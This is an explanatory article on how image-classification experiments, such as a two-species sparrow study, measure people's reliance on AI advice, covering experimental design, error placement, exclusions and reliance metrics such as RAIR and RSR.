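# Image-classification tasks as a measure of human reliance on AI advice

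## What does it mean to rely on AI advice, and why study it with pictures?

Image-classification tasks are a laboratory method for measuring how far people follow the advice of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A participant sorts pictures into named classes while an AI system suggests a class for each one. The researchers know the right class, so they can record how the participant responds to right and wrong suggestions. Researchers study this because people also receive AI advice outside the laboratory. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes a common arrangement in medicine, finance and criminal justice in which the AI recommends and a person, who is free to ignore the recommendation, decides. The person's contribution to accuracy is to catch the AI's mistakes.

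In one trial, a participant sees a photograph of a sparrow with two names under it, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. Next to it are labelled example pictures of each species, called reference images, and a line of text with the AI's answer, Le Conte's. The participant was leaning towards Savannah and now has to choose. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked people to tell these two species apart. The reference images follow Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, who supplied one for every species because they did not expect their participants to know birds.

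### Reliance and trust

A participant relies on the AI when its advice determines or changes their answer, as when they answer Le Conte's because the AI named it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist that reliance is something a person does and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a standard definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Bogani and colleagues, for instance, averaged each participant's ratings on eight statements about the AI.

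People can rely on a system they do not trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, mentions the person who has a low opinion of a system but has to use it anyway. For example, a clerk whose employer requires her to process claims with a tool she thinks is poor may accept most of its suggestions because checking each one would take all day. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Conversely, a birdwatcher might think an AI is excellent and still overrule it on a sparrow she has seen a hundred times. A trust questionnaire would rank the birdwatcher above the clerk, but a count of accepted suggestions would reverse the order.

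Picture tasks also suit the study of reliance better than the study of trust because their stakes are low. Trust, as defined above, requires having something to lose, and Lai and colleagues warn that a low-stakes task may not meet that requirement. A participant who mislabels a sparrow loses a few cents, or a chance at a small bonus.

### Too much, too little, and better than either alone

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues also use over-reliance more broadly to mean handing a system a task that a person should have kept, which an experiment made of single picture trials cannot measure. Two common explanations are automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence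 against it, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system's accurate recommendations, for instance after seeing it make a mistake.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis favour a slightly stricter definition, in which the person must also be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This matters when the AI is very accurate, because a participant who accepts all its advice will score well but has only complied, and will be wrong every time the AI is.

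A related standard is complementary performance, where the person with the AI is more accurate than either alone. Beating the AI's accuracy is usually harder than beating the person's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, copying all its answers will raise the person's score, but only to the AI's level. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why anyone would then keep the person in the process, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

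Bogani and colleagues gave each participant ten photographs of sparrows to label as one of two species. The AI's label was right for eight of them, so someone who copied it every time would score eight. Rejecting the AI's label meant choosing the other species, which was right only when the AI was wrong. A participant could therefore beat the AI only by rejecting more wrong labels than right ones, and only two labels were wrong. A participant who fails to beat the AI is not always at fault. Steyvers and Kumar point out that if one partner is much more accurate and the two tend to make the same mistakes, even perfect choices between their answers will not produce a better result.

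Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory verdicts. A made-up case with the same ten sparrows shows how. Suppose a participant would get six right alone but gets seven right with the AI, after accepting both of its wrong labels and rejecting one of its right ones. The AI alone gets eight right, so the participant should have relied on it more, which looks like under-reliance. But two of the participant's three mistakes came from following wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance.

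Guo and colleagues also object that the definition is all or nothing. It counts one mistake whenever a person follows wrong advice, though the error is much smaller if her own guess was about as likely to be right as the AI's than if her own judgement was far more reliable. They propose asking how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the AI, and speaking of over-reliance only when a real person follows it more often than that. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because following an AI that is usually correct can be sensible even on an occasion when the AI is wrong. The outcome-based definition is still the typical one, and it is convenient because it requires little more than an answer key.

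### The judge and the advisor

Researchers adapted the basic design of these experiments from older work on how people take advice from each other. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) gets advice from another (the advisor) and decides what to do with it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers later replaced the human advisor with an AI, in studies that surged around 2020 and mostly used models that output a single label. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the stages: the human makes an initial prediction, the AI gives its advice, and the human makes a final decision. This design doesn't require pictures, and participants in that study made predictions about a person from a written profile.

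An experiment with these stages has a sequential design. In the sparrow trial, the participant would answer Savannah, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. In a concurrent design, the photograph and the AI's label appear together and the participant answers once. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the names "human-first" and "AI-first" for much the same contrast.

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of both kinds and explain the drawbacks of each. When participants answer only once, agreement is ambiguous, because someone who answers Le Conte's may have taken the advice or may have thought it was a Le Conte's all along. Having participants answer before and after the advice shows whether they changed their minds. But in many real applications, people see the software's recommendation before they commit to a verdict, because showing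 it immediately is simpler and faster. The concurrent design is closer to that, but researchers who use it need some other way to estimate what people would have answered unaided. Bogani and colleagues had a separate group classify the sparrows with no AI, while Tejeda and colleagues had the same people alternate between blocks of trials with and without help.

If a person's first answer already matches the AI's, comparing it with their final answer shows nothing about reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's level of reliance as the probability that they go with the AI when the two disagree. Trials that begin in agreement still count towards accuracy but are excluded from the reliance measure.

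Most researchers use a sequential or a concurrent design. Raees and Papangelis found the sequential design in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed and the concurrent design in 4, with some papers using both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats a step-wise procedure as necessary for measuring appropriate reliance when the AI makes systematic errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants categorised images without advice in one session and the same images with advice in a second. Other researchers delay the advice or give it only when the participant asks. The timing may change people's behaviour as well as the measurement. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

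### Why pictures

The judge could face almost any question, and the experiments that Lai and colleagues survey range from predicting whether a defendant will reoffend to recommending music. The first advantage of pictures is that they can have known correct answers, which researchers need in order to tell which advice was wrong and count over-reliance. Bogani and colleagues and Casolin and colleagues both took their photographs from CUB, a widely used collection of bird images in which every picture carries a species label. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that there may be no single correct answer when the advice is moral or personal. Two people can also disagree about whether an online comment is "toxic", an example from Lai and colleagues, without either being able to prove the other wrong.

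Experimenters can also adjust how hard a picture is. Casolin and colleagues chose birds partly because the task gets harder as the species get more alike. They also rated each photograph from 1 (a clear view of the bird) to 4 (barely visible because of pixelation or bad lighting). Tejeda and colleagues added varying amounts of visual noise to images that participants sorted into 16 categories.

This adjustment matters because people are very good at recognising things. Lai and colleagues regard ordinary object recognition as a poor choice for research on AI advice, since people have little to gain from help with it, and any improvement may just mean that the AI made up for lapses of attention. Participants have a real use for the advice when the image is noisy or they have to tell apart two sparrows that look alike.

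Picture trials are also short. Some of the student participants in Casolin and colleagues' study received course credit for 15 minutes. Each participant classified twelve birds, answering twice for each, and then tried to predict the AI's suggestion on four more. The number of trials matters because only trials with wrong advice can show over-reliance. The AI was wrong on five of the twelve birds, so each participant had at most five chances to follow bad advice, and fewer chances to give up a right answer for it.

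The task also requires little prior knowledge when participants can see reference images, so researchers can recruit students or online workers instead of ornithologists. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed relied on lay participants. Casolin and colleagues used reference images partly to avoid the wide variation in participants' performance seen in an earlier experiment with the same bird collection.

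Researchers can also control the AI's mistakes. Casolin and colleagues set their AI to be right on 7 of 12 trials (58%) because participants in their pilot studies did about that well, so blind copying would not help the average person much. Tejeda and colleagues used three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people, one about equal and one more accurate. Bogani and colleagues used a real model but selected from its output so that each participant saw eight correct labels and two wrong ones, one for each species. Some researchers make up the AI's answers instead of using a model, as in about 7 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This gives them full control over how often the AI errs and in what way. Lai and colleagues see the appeal, but caution that invented model behaviour is hard to make realistic, and that unrealistic behaviour weakens a study's conclusions.

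Using the results to draw conclusions about AI advice in general assumes that following a label in a task like this represents following advice elsewhere. In favor of this assumption, people already use AI to identify birds, in the Merlin app for example, and Casolin and colleagues repeat a comparison between bird classification and diagnosis from medical images. The task of a radiologist looking at a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it looks much like that of the participant with the sparrow, though the radiologist has years of training and far more is at stake. The resemblance is weaker for chat assistants. Their answers can be partly right, arrive over many turns, and often concern questions with no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that there may therefore be no single point at which the user accepts or rejects anything.

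## How is such an experiment built?

Researchers building one of these experiments have to choose the pictures, when the AI will be wrong, and what to tell the participants. The sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues illustrates these steps well because it is simple and they published nearly every detail, including the wording of the instructions. They tested a type of AI called a concept bottleneck model, which first detects features that a person can also see, such as a striped chest, and then uses them to choose a label. They wanted to know whether people do better when they can see or change the features than when they see only the label.

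### A sparrow study from start to finish

Bogani and colleagues chose two of the 200 species in the CUB collection, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow, because the visible differences between them made the task manageable but not easy. Their model used six features. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides indicated Le Conte's, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest indicated Savannah. The model correctly labelled 81.4% of the 59 test photographs of these species. The researchers selected 20 photographs, 16 that the model had labelled correctly and 4 that it had mislabelled, with equal numbers of each species. They left out any picture in which the bird faced away or something hid its chest. In a small pilot, participants got 73% right without help and 82% with the model's label.

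The main study recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them into four groups. One group had no AI. Another saw the model's label under each photograph. A third also saw six boxes, one for each feature, coloured blue if the model had detected the feature and grey if it had not. The last group could click on the boxes to switch features on or off and see whether the label changed.

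Bogani and colleagues recruited 551 people and kept 342, with 85 or 86 in each group. Everyone read the instructions, looked at three example photographs of each species and did two practice trials. The groups with AI also read a warning that the system could make mistakes and that trusting it blindly could lower their accuracy. Participants then classified ten photographs in random order, five of each species, and rated their confidence each time. The model's label was right for four of every five photographs. Nobody learned whether an answer was correct. Participants earned £1.30, and the five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

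| Group | All ten photographs | Eight that the AI labelled correctly | Two that the AI mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and changeable features | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report the 60% in the bottom row. The other three figures in that column are calculated from published percentages. For instance, the label-only group got 7.9 of the ten photographs right on average, including 6.8 of the eight with a correct label, so they got 1.1 of the other two right, or 55%. Because the published percentages are rounded, these three figures could be off by four or five points.

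Both groups that saw the features were significantly more accurate overall than the group with no AI, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large (p = .016 and p = .005). The label-only group's six-point lead over the group with no AI was not significant, and neither were the differences among the three groups with AI. On photographs that the AI labelled correctly, all three did significantly better than the group with no AI. On photographs that it mislabelled, they all did worse, but not significantly. The best group was only three points more accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time, and the label-only group would have gained a point by copying every label.

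Of the 86 people who could change the features, 30 never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86% overall and 65% on mislabelled photographs, and the overall figure is then just significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = .049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who change features may simply be more careful, but they doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding those who made no changes had no comparable effect in a parallel study, where people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Participants were also more likely to change features that the model had got wrong (33%) than those it had got right (5%). They were more confident in their answers than the group with no AI, but average trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups with AI.

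### Why two wrong labels are too few

The label-only group was about 11 points more accurate than the unaided group when the AI was right, and about 14 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Only the 11-point difference was statistically significant.

Estimates are less precise for wrong labels than for correct ones because there are fewer answers. In the label-only group, 85 people each classified eight photographs with correct labels and two with wrong ones, giving 680 answers for correct labels and 170 for wrong ones. If every answer were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be about 4 percentage points for correct labels and about 10 for wrong ones.

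Bogani and colleagues also made 12 comparisons in this analysis and multiplied each p-value by 12. This is the Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution against false alarms. With it, a drop would have to be at least about 15 points to count as significant. The real threshold is higher because answers from the same person, or about the same photograph, tend to be similar. For the label-only group's drop, p was about .008 before the correction and .101 after. The group that saw the features but could not change them had a drop of roughly 19 points, and the correction raised p from about .005 to .058.

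The wrong labels may still have done harm, but the study had too few of them to establish it. A drop from 69% to 55% means one extra mistake for every seven wrong labels, which would matter a great deal in a hospital.

Recruiting more people would solve only part of the problem. All the wrong labels belonged to four photographs, and each participant saw two of them. If one of the four happened to show an odd-looking Savannah sparrow, that photograph could still skew the results however many people took part. Extra participants also wouldn't help in judging an individual, since each person can follow wrong advice at most twice.

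Showing each person more wrong labels requires a longer session or a less accurate AI. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes ten mistakes in 50 trials. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did 50 rounds of a task with blurred pictures. Casolin and colleagues kept their session short and still showed each person five wrong labels, but their AI was right only 58% of the time, which is much less accurate than any tool people would be likely to adopt.

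### Choosing the classes and the pictures

A person guessing between two species will agree with a wrong label half the time without being influenced by it. In the sparrow study, about 31% of the unaided group's answers to the mislabelled photographs matched the AI's wrong label, which that group never saw. The label-only group matched it about 45% of the time, a difference of about 14 percentage points. Counting the full 45% as over-reliance would exaggerate the AI's influence roughly threefold.

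A person's agreement with the AI is more informative when there are more classes to choose from. *Barriers to AI Adoption* used 16 everyday classes, from airplane to truck, so someone guessing at random would match the AI's wrong answer only about once in 16 attempts. But someone who rejects the AI's wrong label can still choose another wrong one from the remaining 15, so researchers have to record which wrong answer the person gave to tell whether it matched the AI's.

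The similarity of the classes matters as much as their number. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, used biological classification to control similarity. They showed people a bird and asked which of five other photographs showed the same kind. In the easy trials, the five birds came from different orders, the broadest groups used in the study. In the medium trials, the birds shared an order but not a family, and in the hard trials they differed only in species.

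Similar classes make people less sure of their own answers and make the AI's mistakes more believable. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that people most often got wrong when they had to accept or reject a classifier's label, and these were mostly confusions between similar-looking species. With one classifier, 21 users accepted "Western gull" for a California gull, and with another, eight accepted "Savannah sparrow" for a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow. These counts come only from photographs that fewer than a quarter of users judged correctly, so they don't give the general rate of such mistakes. Still, they suggest why a study of lookalikes will find more over-reliance than a study of cats and trucks, where wrong labels are easier to spot.

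Researchers can also make a task harder by degrading the pictures. The images in *Barriers to AI Adoption* come from a set that includes each picture at several noise levels, so an experimenter can raise the difficulty without changing the object or the classes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, asked participants to identify aircraft within 10 or 7 seconds, with some of the identifying features partly or fully hidden. In the hardest scenarios, one of the three distinguishing features was fully hidden. The picture might then not contain enough information to identify the aircraft, so a participant could follow wrong advice without overlooking anything.

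Researchers can also leave the pictures unaltered and use expert ratings to estimate how hard they are. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists had classified each cell and rated from 1 to 5 how typical it was of its kind, and the researchers used the average rating to sort the cells into five levels of difficulty. They kept only the 549 images on which all three specialists agreed. This gives them a trustworthy answer key but excludes the cells that specialists disagree about, which may be the ones for which a doctor would most want a second opinion.

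These choices affect reliance before the AI gives any advice. Lai and colleagues warn that a harder task may raise people's baseline reliance on the AI, so the results may not carry over to settings where people outperform it.

### Class names and reference images

A class name only helps someone who knows what it refers to. Chang and colleagues argue that most people learn nothing from software that answers "Whip-poor-will" or "Mallard". Similarly, a participant who has never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow can't judge whether that label fits the bird, so she can only accept or reject it based on her general impression of the AI.

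In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested how much this kind of familiarity matters. They showed 96 people an image classifier's answers, with examples meant to explain them, for ordinary handwritten digits and for digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found what they saw, whether the classification was right or wrong. A researcher who uses unfamiliar classes without giving people a way to learn them may therefore be measuring how people cope when they don't understand the question.

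Reference images are the usual remedy for wide differences in skill among participants, which Casolin and colleagues hoped to avoid by using them. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), an earlier bird study with 136 participants of varying expertise, found that expertise influenced reliance. An experienced birdwatcher makes few mistakes for the AI to correct and has good reason to overrule it, while a beginner who is guessing has good reason to follow it. If one group happens to include more experienced birdwatchers, that group will look less reliant whatever the AI shows them.

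A reference image should narrow the gap between beginners and experts, because it lets beginners compare features, such as eyebrows and chests, that experts already know to look for. That is plausible, but Casolin and colleagues gave the images to every group, so they could not measure how much the images helped. Some differences certainly remain, because people also vary in how well they compare pictures. Chang and colleagues gave 200 people the matching task, where the answer options were photographs and nobody needed to know a name, and the scores still spread out in a bell curve.

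Narrowing the gap also makes the participants less like the people who use such software. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) chose the bird identification app Merlin for a study of real users partly because they vary so much in their knowledge of birds and AI. An experiment in which everyone starts at a similar level gives cleaner comparisons between interfaces, but it can't show how beginners and experts differ.

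Reference images also let people check the AI. If the AI labels a bird Savannah, a participant can see dark streaks on the chest of the Savannah example and check whether the bird in front of her has them. Without the example, she could catch a mistake only if she already knew the species. Automation bias requires evidence against the AI's suggestion, and a complete novice with no examples has none. Researchers can more reasonably conclude that a participant relied too much on the AI if she followed a wrong label with the right example beside her.

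How well the examples work depends on when people see them. Casolin and colleagues let participants use them while answering. Bogani and colleagues put them on an instruction page, so a participant who was unsure about a bird on the eighth trial might have to remember what a Savannah sparrow looked like. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gave novices a longer lesson of 40 example cells, shown four at a time and only before the task.

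Participants who have seen only perfect examples may be unable to match a blurry or unusual image to any of them. The 40 cells therefore included easy and hard examples in the same proportions as the full set of images.

### The AI and its mistakes

The AI's accuracy determines how much people can gain by following it. In the sparrow study, the AI was right 80% of the time and unaided participants were right 73% of the time, so someone who couldn't tell which of the AI's labels were wrong would have done best to copy them all. Matching the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people, as Casolin and colleagues did, largely removes this incentive.

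Participants usually don't know these figures, so the researcher's description of the AI matters. Bogani and colleagues said only that the AI had been trained for the task and could make mistakes. Casolin and colleagues described theirs as about as accurate as an average person. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants read how much testing and training their adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, had undergone. A glowing description may lead people to follow advice they would otherwise question, in which case the experiment partly measures their trust in the description.

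Using a real model limits how many wrong answers researchers can show participants. The sparrow model got only 11 of its 59 test photographs wrong, and Bogani and colleagues used four of these after screening the pictures and balancing the species. Researchers who write the AI's answers themselves, a method known as Wizard of Oz, don't have this limit. *What is Human in Judgment?* used eight kinds of advice, which varied by source (human or AI), confidence (high or low) and accuracy (accurate or inaccurate). Using a real model's output for all eight would be difficult because a good model is seldom both very confident and wrong.

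Participants may be able to find the cause of a real model's mistake, which may not be possible when the mistake is invented. When Bogani and colleagues gave their model the correct features, it labelled all 59 photographs correctly, so each of its wrong labels came from features it had missed or wrongly detected. Participants who could see the feature boxes had a chance of spotting these errors.

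Researchers must also decide which pictures the AI gets wrong. *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes a useful mixture. Some pictures look simple to people, but the AI misclassifies them. Others are extremely hard for people and the AI gets them right, so blind copying is the best strategy. With a third kind, people who first answer wrongly may recognise the right answer when they look again after the AI suggests it. If all the AI's mistakes are on pictures that people find easy, participants will catch most of them and over-reliance will look rare. Moving the same number of mistakes to hard pictures would make it look common, with the same people and an equally accurate AI. In the sparrow study, the unaided group did almost as well on the mislabelled photographs as on the rest, so the mistakes fell on pictures of about average difficulty.

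An AI's mistakes can also be concentrated in one class. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant one wrong label per species. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* compared a model balanced across classes with an unbalanced one and found that, with the balanced model, participants moved away from relying mainly on their own judgement, and 20 of 46 made good use of both their own judgement and the AI's advice. Two AIs with the same overall accuracy could therefore produce different levels of reliance if one makes most of its mistakes on a single class.

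### Feedback, attention checks and exclusions

Casolin and colleagues withheld scores until the end, because participants who found out after each trial whether they were right could work out how good the AI was. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback, partly to limit learning and partly because people who use such systems often can't verify an answer straight away. Without feedback, the tenth trial measures much the same thing as the first. But the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use the AI better, as someone who works with the same tool every day might.

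Feedback can also be partial. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers learned when their choice matched the AI's recommendation and then moved on to the next image without learning whether the choice was correct.

Online participants sometimes click through a study without reading it, so researchers test whether they are paying attention. Casolin and colleagues made people pass a short quiz on the instructions before they could start. Bogani and colleagues included two attention checks and excluded anyone who failed either or left the browser tab more than three times. They excluded 209 of their 551 participants, 196 of whom had failed an attention check.

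Of the 196 people lost for failing the checks, 130 were in the group with no AI, 38 in the label-only group, 19 in the group that saw fixed features, and 9 in the group that could change them. Nearly 60% of the no-AI group failed, compared with about one in ten of the people who could change features. Bogani and colleagues suggest that participants with no AI missed the instructions in the checks because they were not used to finding text on the screen.

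Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they may differ after one has lost most of its members. This weakens every comparison with the unaided group. If the unaided people who passed the checks were unusually careful, their 73% is higher than a typical group would have scored, and the AI helped more than it seems. Their carefulness would also have raised their score on the mislabelled photographs, making the wrong labels look more harmful than they were.

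After the first 400 participants, Bogani and colleagues stopped assigning people entirely at random and placed the rest so that every group would end up with at least 85. They got the same results from the first 400 alone, so the change in assignment doesn't explain the findings. But the uneven exclusions had already begun by then and could still have affected the results. Their email study lost only 9% of its participants, and they suspect that people were less engaged when classifying unfamiliar birds.

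## How is reliance calculated from people's answers?

In a sequential design, the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Researchers calculate reliance by counting the trials that fit certain patterns and dividing by some total. The same answers can produce very different scores, depending on which patterns and which total the researchers choose.

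A hypothetical participant sorts 100 photographs into Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, she is right on 70. She and the AI are both right on 55 photographs and both wrong on 5. Only the AI is right on 25, and she switches to its answer on 15 of these. Only she is right on the remaining 15 photographs, and she gives up her right answer on 6 of them. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Her final answers are right on 79 photographs, one fewer than the AI's.

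### Three sets of names for eight patterns

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the papers they reviewed, and each view has its own names for the patterns of right and wrong answers. In the codes below, the three digits stand for the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | Trials in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance |
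| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
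| 101 | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 papers take the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final answer matter. A participant who ends up wrong after wrong advice has over-relied, whatever she thought beforehand, so 000 and 100 both count as over-reliance. Researchers can therefore use this view with a concurrent design, where there is no first answer.

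Another 10 papers take the appropriateness view from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). These papers count only the four patterns in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

The remaining two papers take the technology dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. They were interested in the power a technology has over its users' decisions and whether that power does good or harm, so every name begins with "beneficial" or "detrimental". The rest of the name can be confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" (011) means that someone corrected a mistake by following correct advice, which is the main reason for having an AI adviser.

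### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of all trials in which the final answer matches the AI's:

$$\text{Agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the AI's}}{\text{all trials}} = \frac{55 + 15 + 6 + 5}{100} = 81\%$$

The agreement rate is easy to calculate and doesn't require a first answer. But the participant's first answers already matched the AI's advice on 60 of the 100 photographs, so she could have ignored the advice completely and still had an agreement rate of 60%.

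The switch rate includes only the trials that began in disagreement:

$$\text{Switch rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{initial disagreements}} = \frac{15 + 6}{25 + 15} = 52.5\%$$

This is a better measure of the AI's effect on her, but it counts the 15 switches that corrected a mistake together with the 6 that caused one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the agreement and switch rates to measure reliance, and separate scores to measure whether the reliance was appropriate. One of these scores is accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. In the example, this is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

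When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. This is the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

Suppose a participant estimates that a photograph shows 40 birds, the AI estimates 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 birds across a gap of 20, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2 for someone who moved halfway. When the task is to choose between two classes, such as two species of sparrow, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the disagreements is the switch rate. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that the weight, like the switch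 rate, doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

### Separating good switches from bad ones

Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements into those where the AI was right and those where the participant was right, and calculate a score for each. Writing $n_{011}$ for the number of trials with pattern 011, and so on, the scores are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

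$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{n_{011}}{n_{011} + n_{010}} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{n_{101}}{n_{101} + n_{100}} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.60$$

RAIR covers the cases where the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and is the share of them in which she switched to the AI's answer. RSR covers the cases where her first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, and is the share in which she kept her answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Under-reliance lowers RAIR and over-reliance lowers RSR, according to *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), which applies the scores to doctors.

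Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of scores the appropriateness of reliance and plot one against the other. They doubt that anyone will reach 1 on both, because some of an AI's errors are random and people have no way to recognise them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from large language models, also combines the two scores into a single number by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the example, this is 0.60 divided by 0.40, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that the participant switched to right and wrong advice at the same rate.

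Neither score counts the 60 trials that began in agreement, because a participant who keeps her answer after the AI agrees with it doesn't reveal whether she relied on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude trials in which a participant abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. She is following neither the AI nor her own first judgement, so they hesitate to call this reliance. These exclusions leave most of the data unused. The AI's agreement may also have had an effect that the answers don't show, for example by stopping her from rechecking a photograph she had got wrong.

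Whether the advice improves accuracy depends on RAIR, RSR and the number of disagreements of each kind. The participant in the example gained 15 right answers and lost 6, so her accuracy rose by 9 points. If she had the same two scores, but there were 10 photographs that only the AI got right and 20 that only she got right, she would gain 6 right answers and lose 8, and her accuracy would fall by 2 points.

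Something similar may have happened in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw its advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, so they adopted right advice and gave up right answers at nearly the same rate (30% and 28%). But they were right on 55.5% of the reviews before seeing the advice, slightly more than the AI, so they had more right answers to lose than mistakes the AI could correct. With advice, they were right on 53.9%, though the researchers found no significant difference between people's accuracy with and without the AI.

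Partly for this reason, Schemmer and colleagues don't set a pass mark for the two scores. They count reliance as appropriate when people reach complementary performance. By this test, the participant in the example fails with 79 right answers against the AI's 80, but would have passed if she had resisted two more wrong labels. It seems odd for the judgment of someone's reliance to depend on two photographs out of 100, which is a good reason to report RAIR and RSR as well.

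### Why over-reliance can be 55%, 40% or 15%

Readers can't interpret the claim that a participant "over-relied on the AI 40% of the time" without knowing which trials the 40% is out of. The same 100 trials can give three different figures for over-reliance, and three for under-reliance, depending on the denominator.

| What the researcher divides by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
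| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 11 of 20 = 55% | 10 of 80 = 12.5% |
| Wrong advice after a right first answer, or right advice after a wrong one | 6 of 15 = 40% | 10 of 25 = 40% |
| All initial disagreements | 6 of 40 = 15% | 10 of 40 = 25% |

The top row follows the traditional view. The AI was wrong on 20 photographs, and the participant's final answer matched its wrong label on 11 of them. But she had chosen the wrong species on 5 of those 11 before she saw the advice. The middle row excludes these 5 from both the count and the total, because she had no right answer to give up. Its figures are 100% minus RSR and 100% minus RAIR.

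Shared mistakes can raise the traditional figure considerably. If there had been 15 of them instead of 5, and still 15 photographs on which only the participant was right, the traditional figure would rise to 21 out of 30, or 70%. The middle figure would still be 40%, because her response to the AI would be the same. A high traditional figure for over-reliance may therefore mean only that people and the AI find the same pictures difficult.

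Shared right answers, by contrast, make the traditional figure for under-reliance misleadingly low. The 55 photographs that she and the AI both got right all count as right advice that she accepted, so the 10 on which she rejected right advice make up a smaller share. Over-reliance therefore looks more than four times as common as under-reliance in the top row, while the two are equal in the middle row. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have concentrated on over-reliance and somewhat neglected under-reliance. The traditional count could encourage this, because it makes rejected advice look rare when people and the AI are both usually right.

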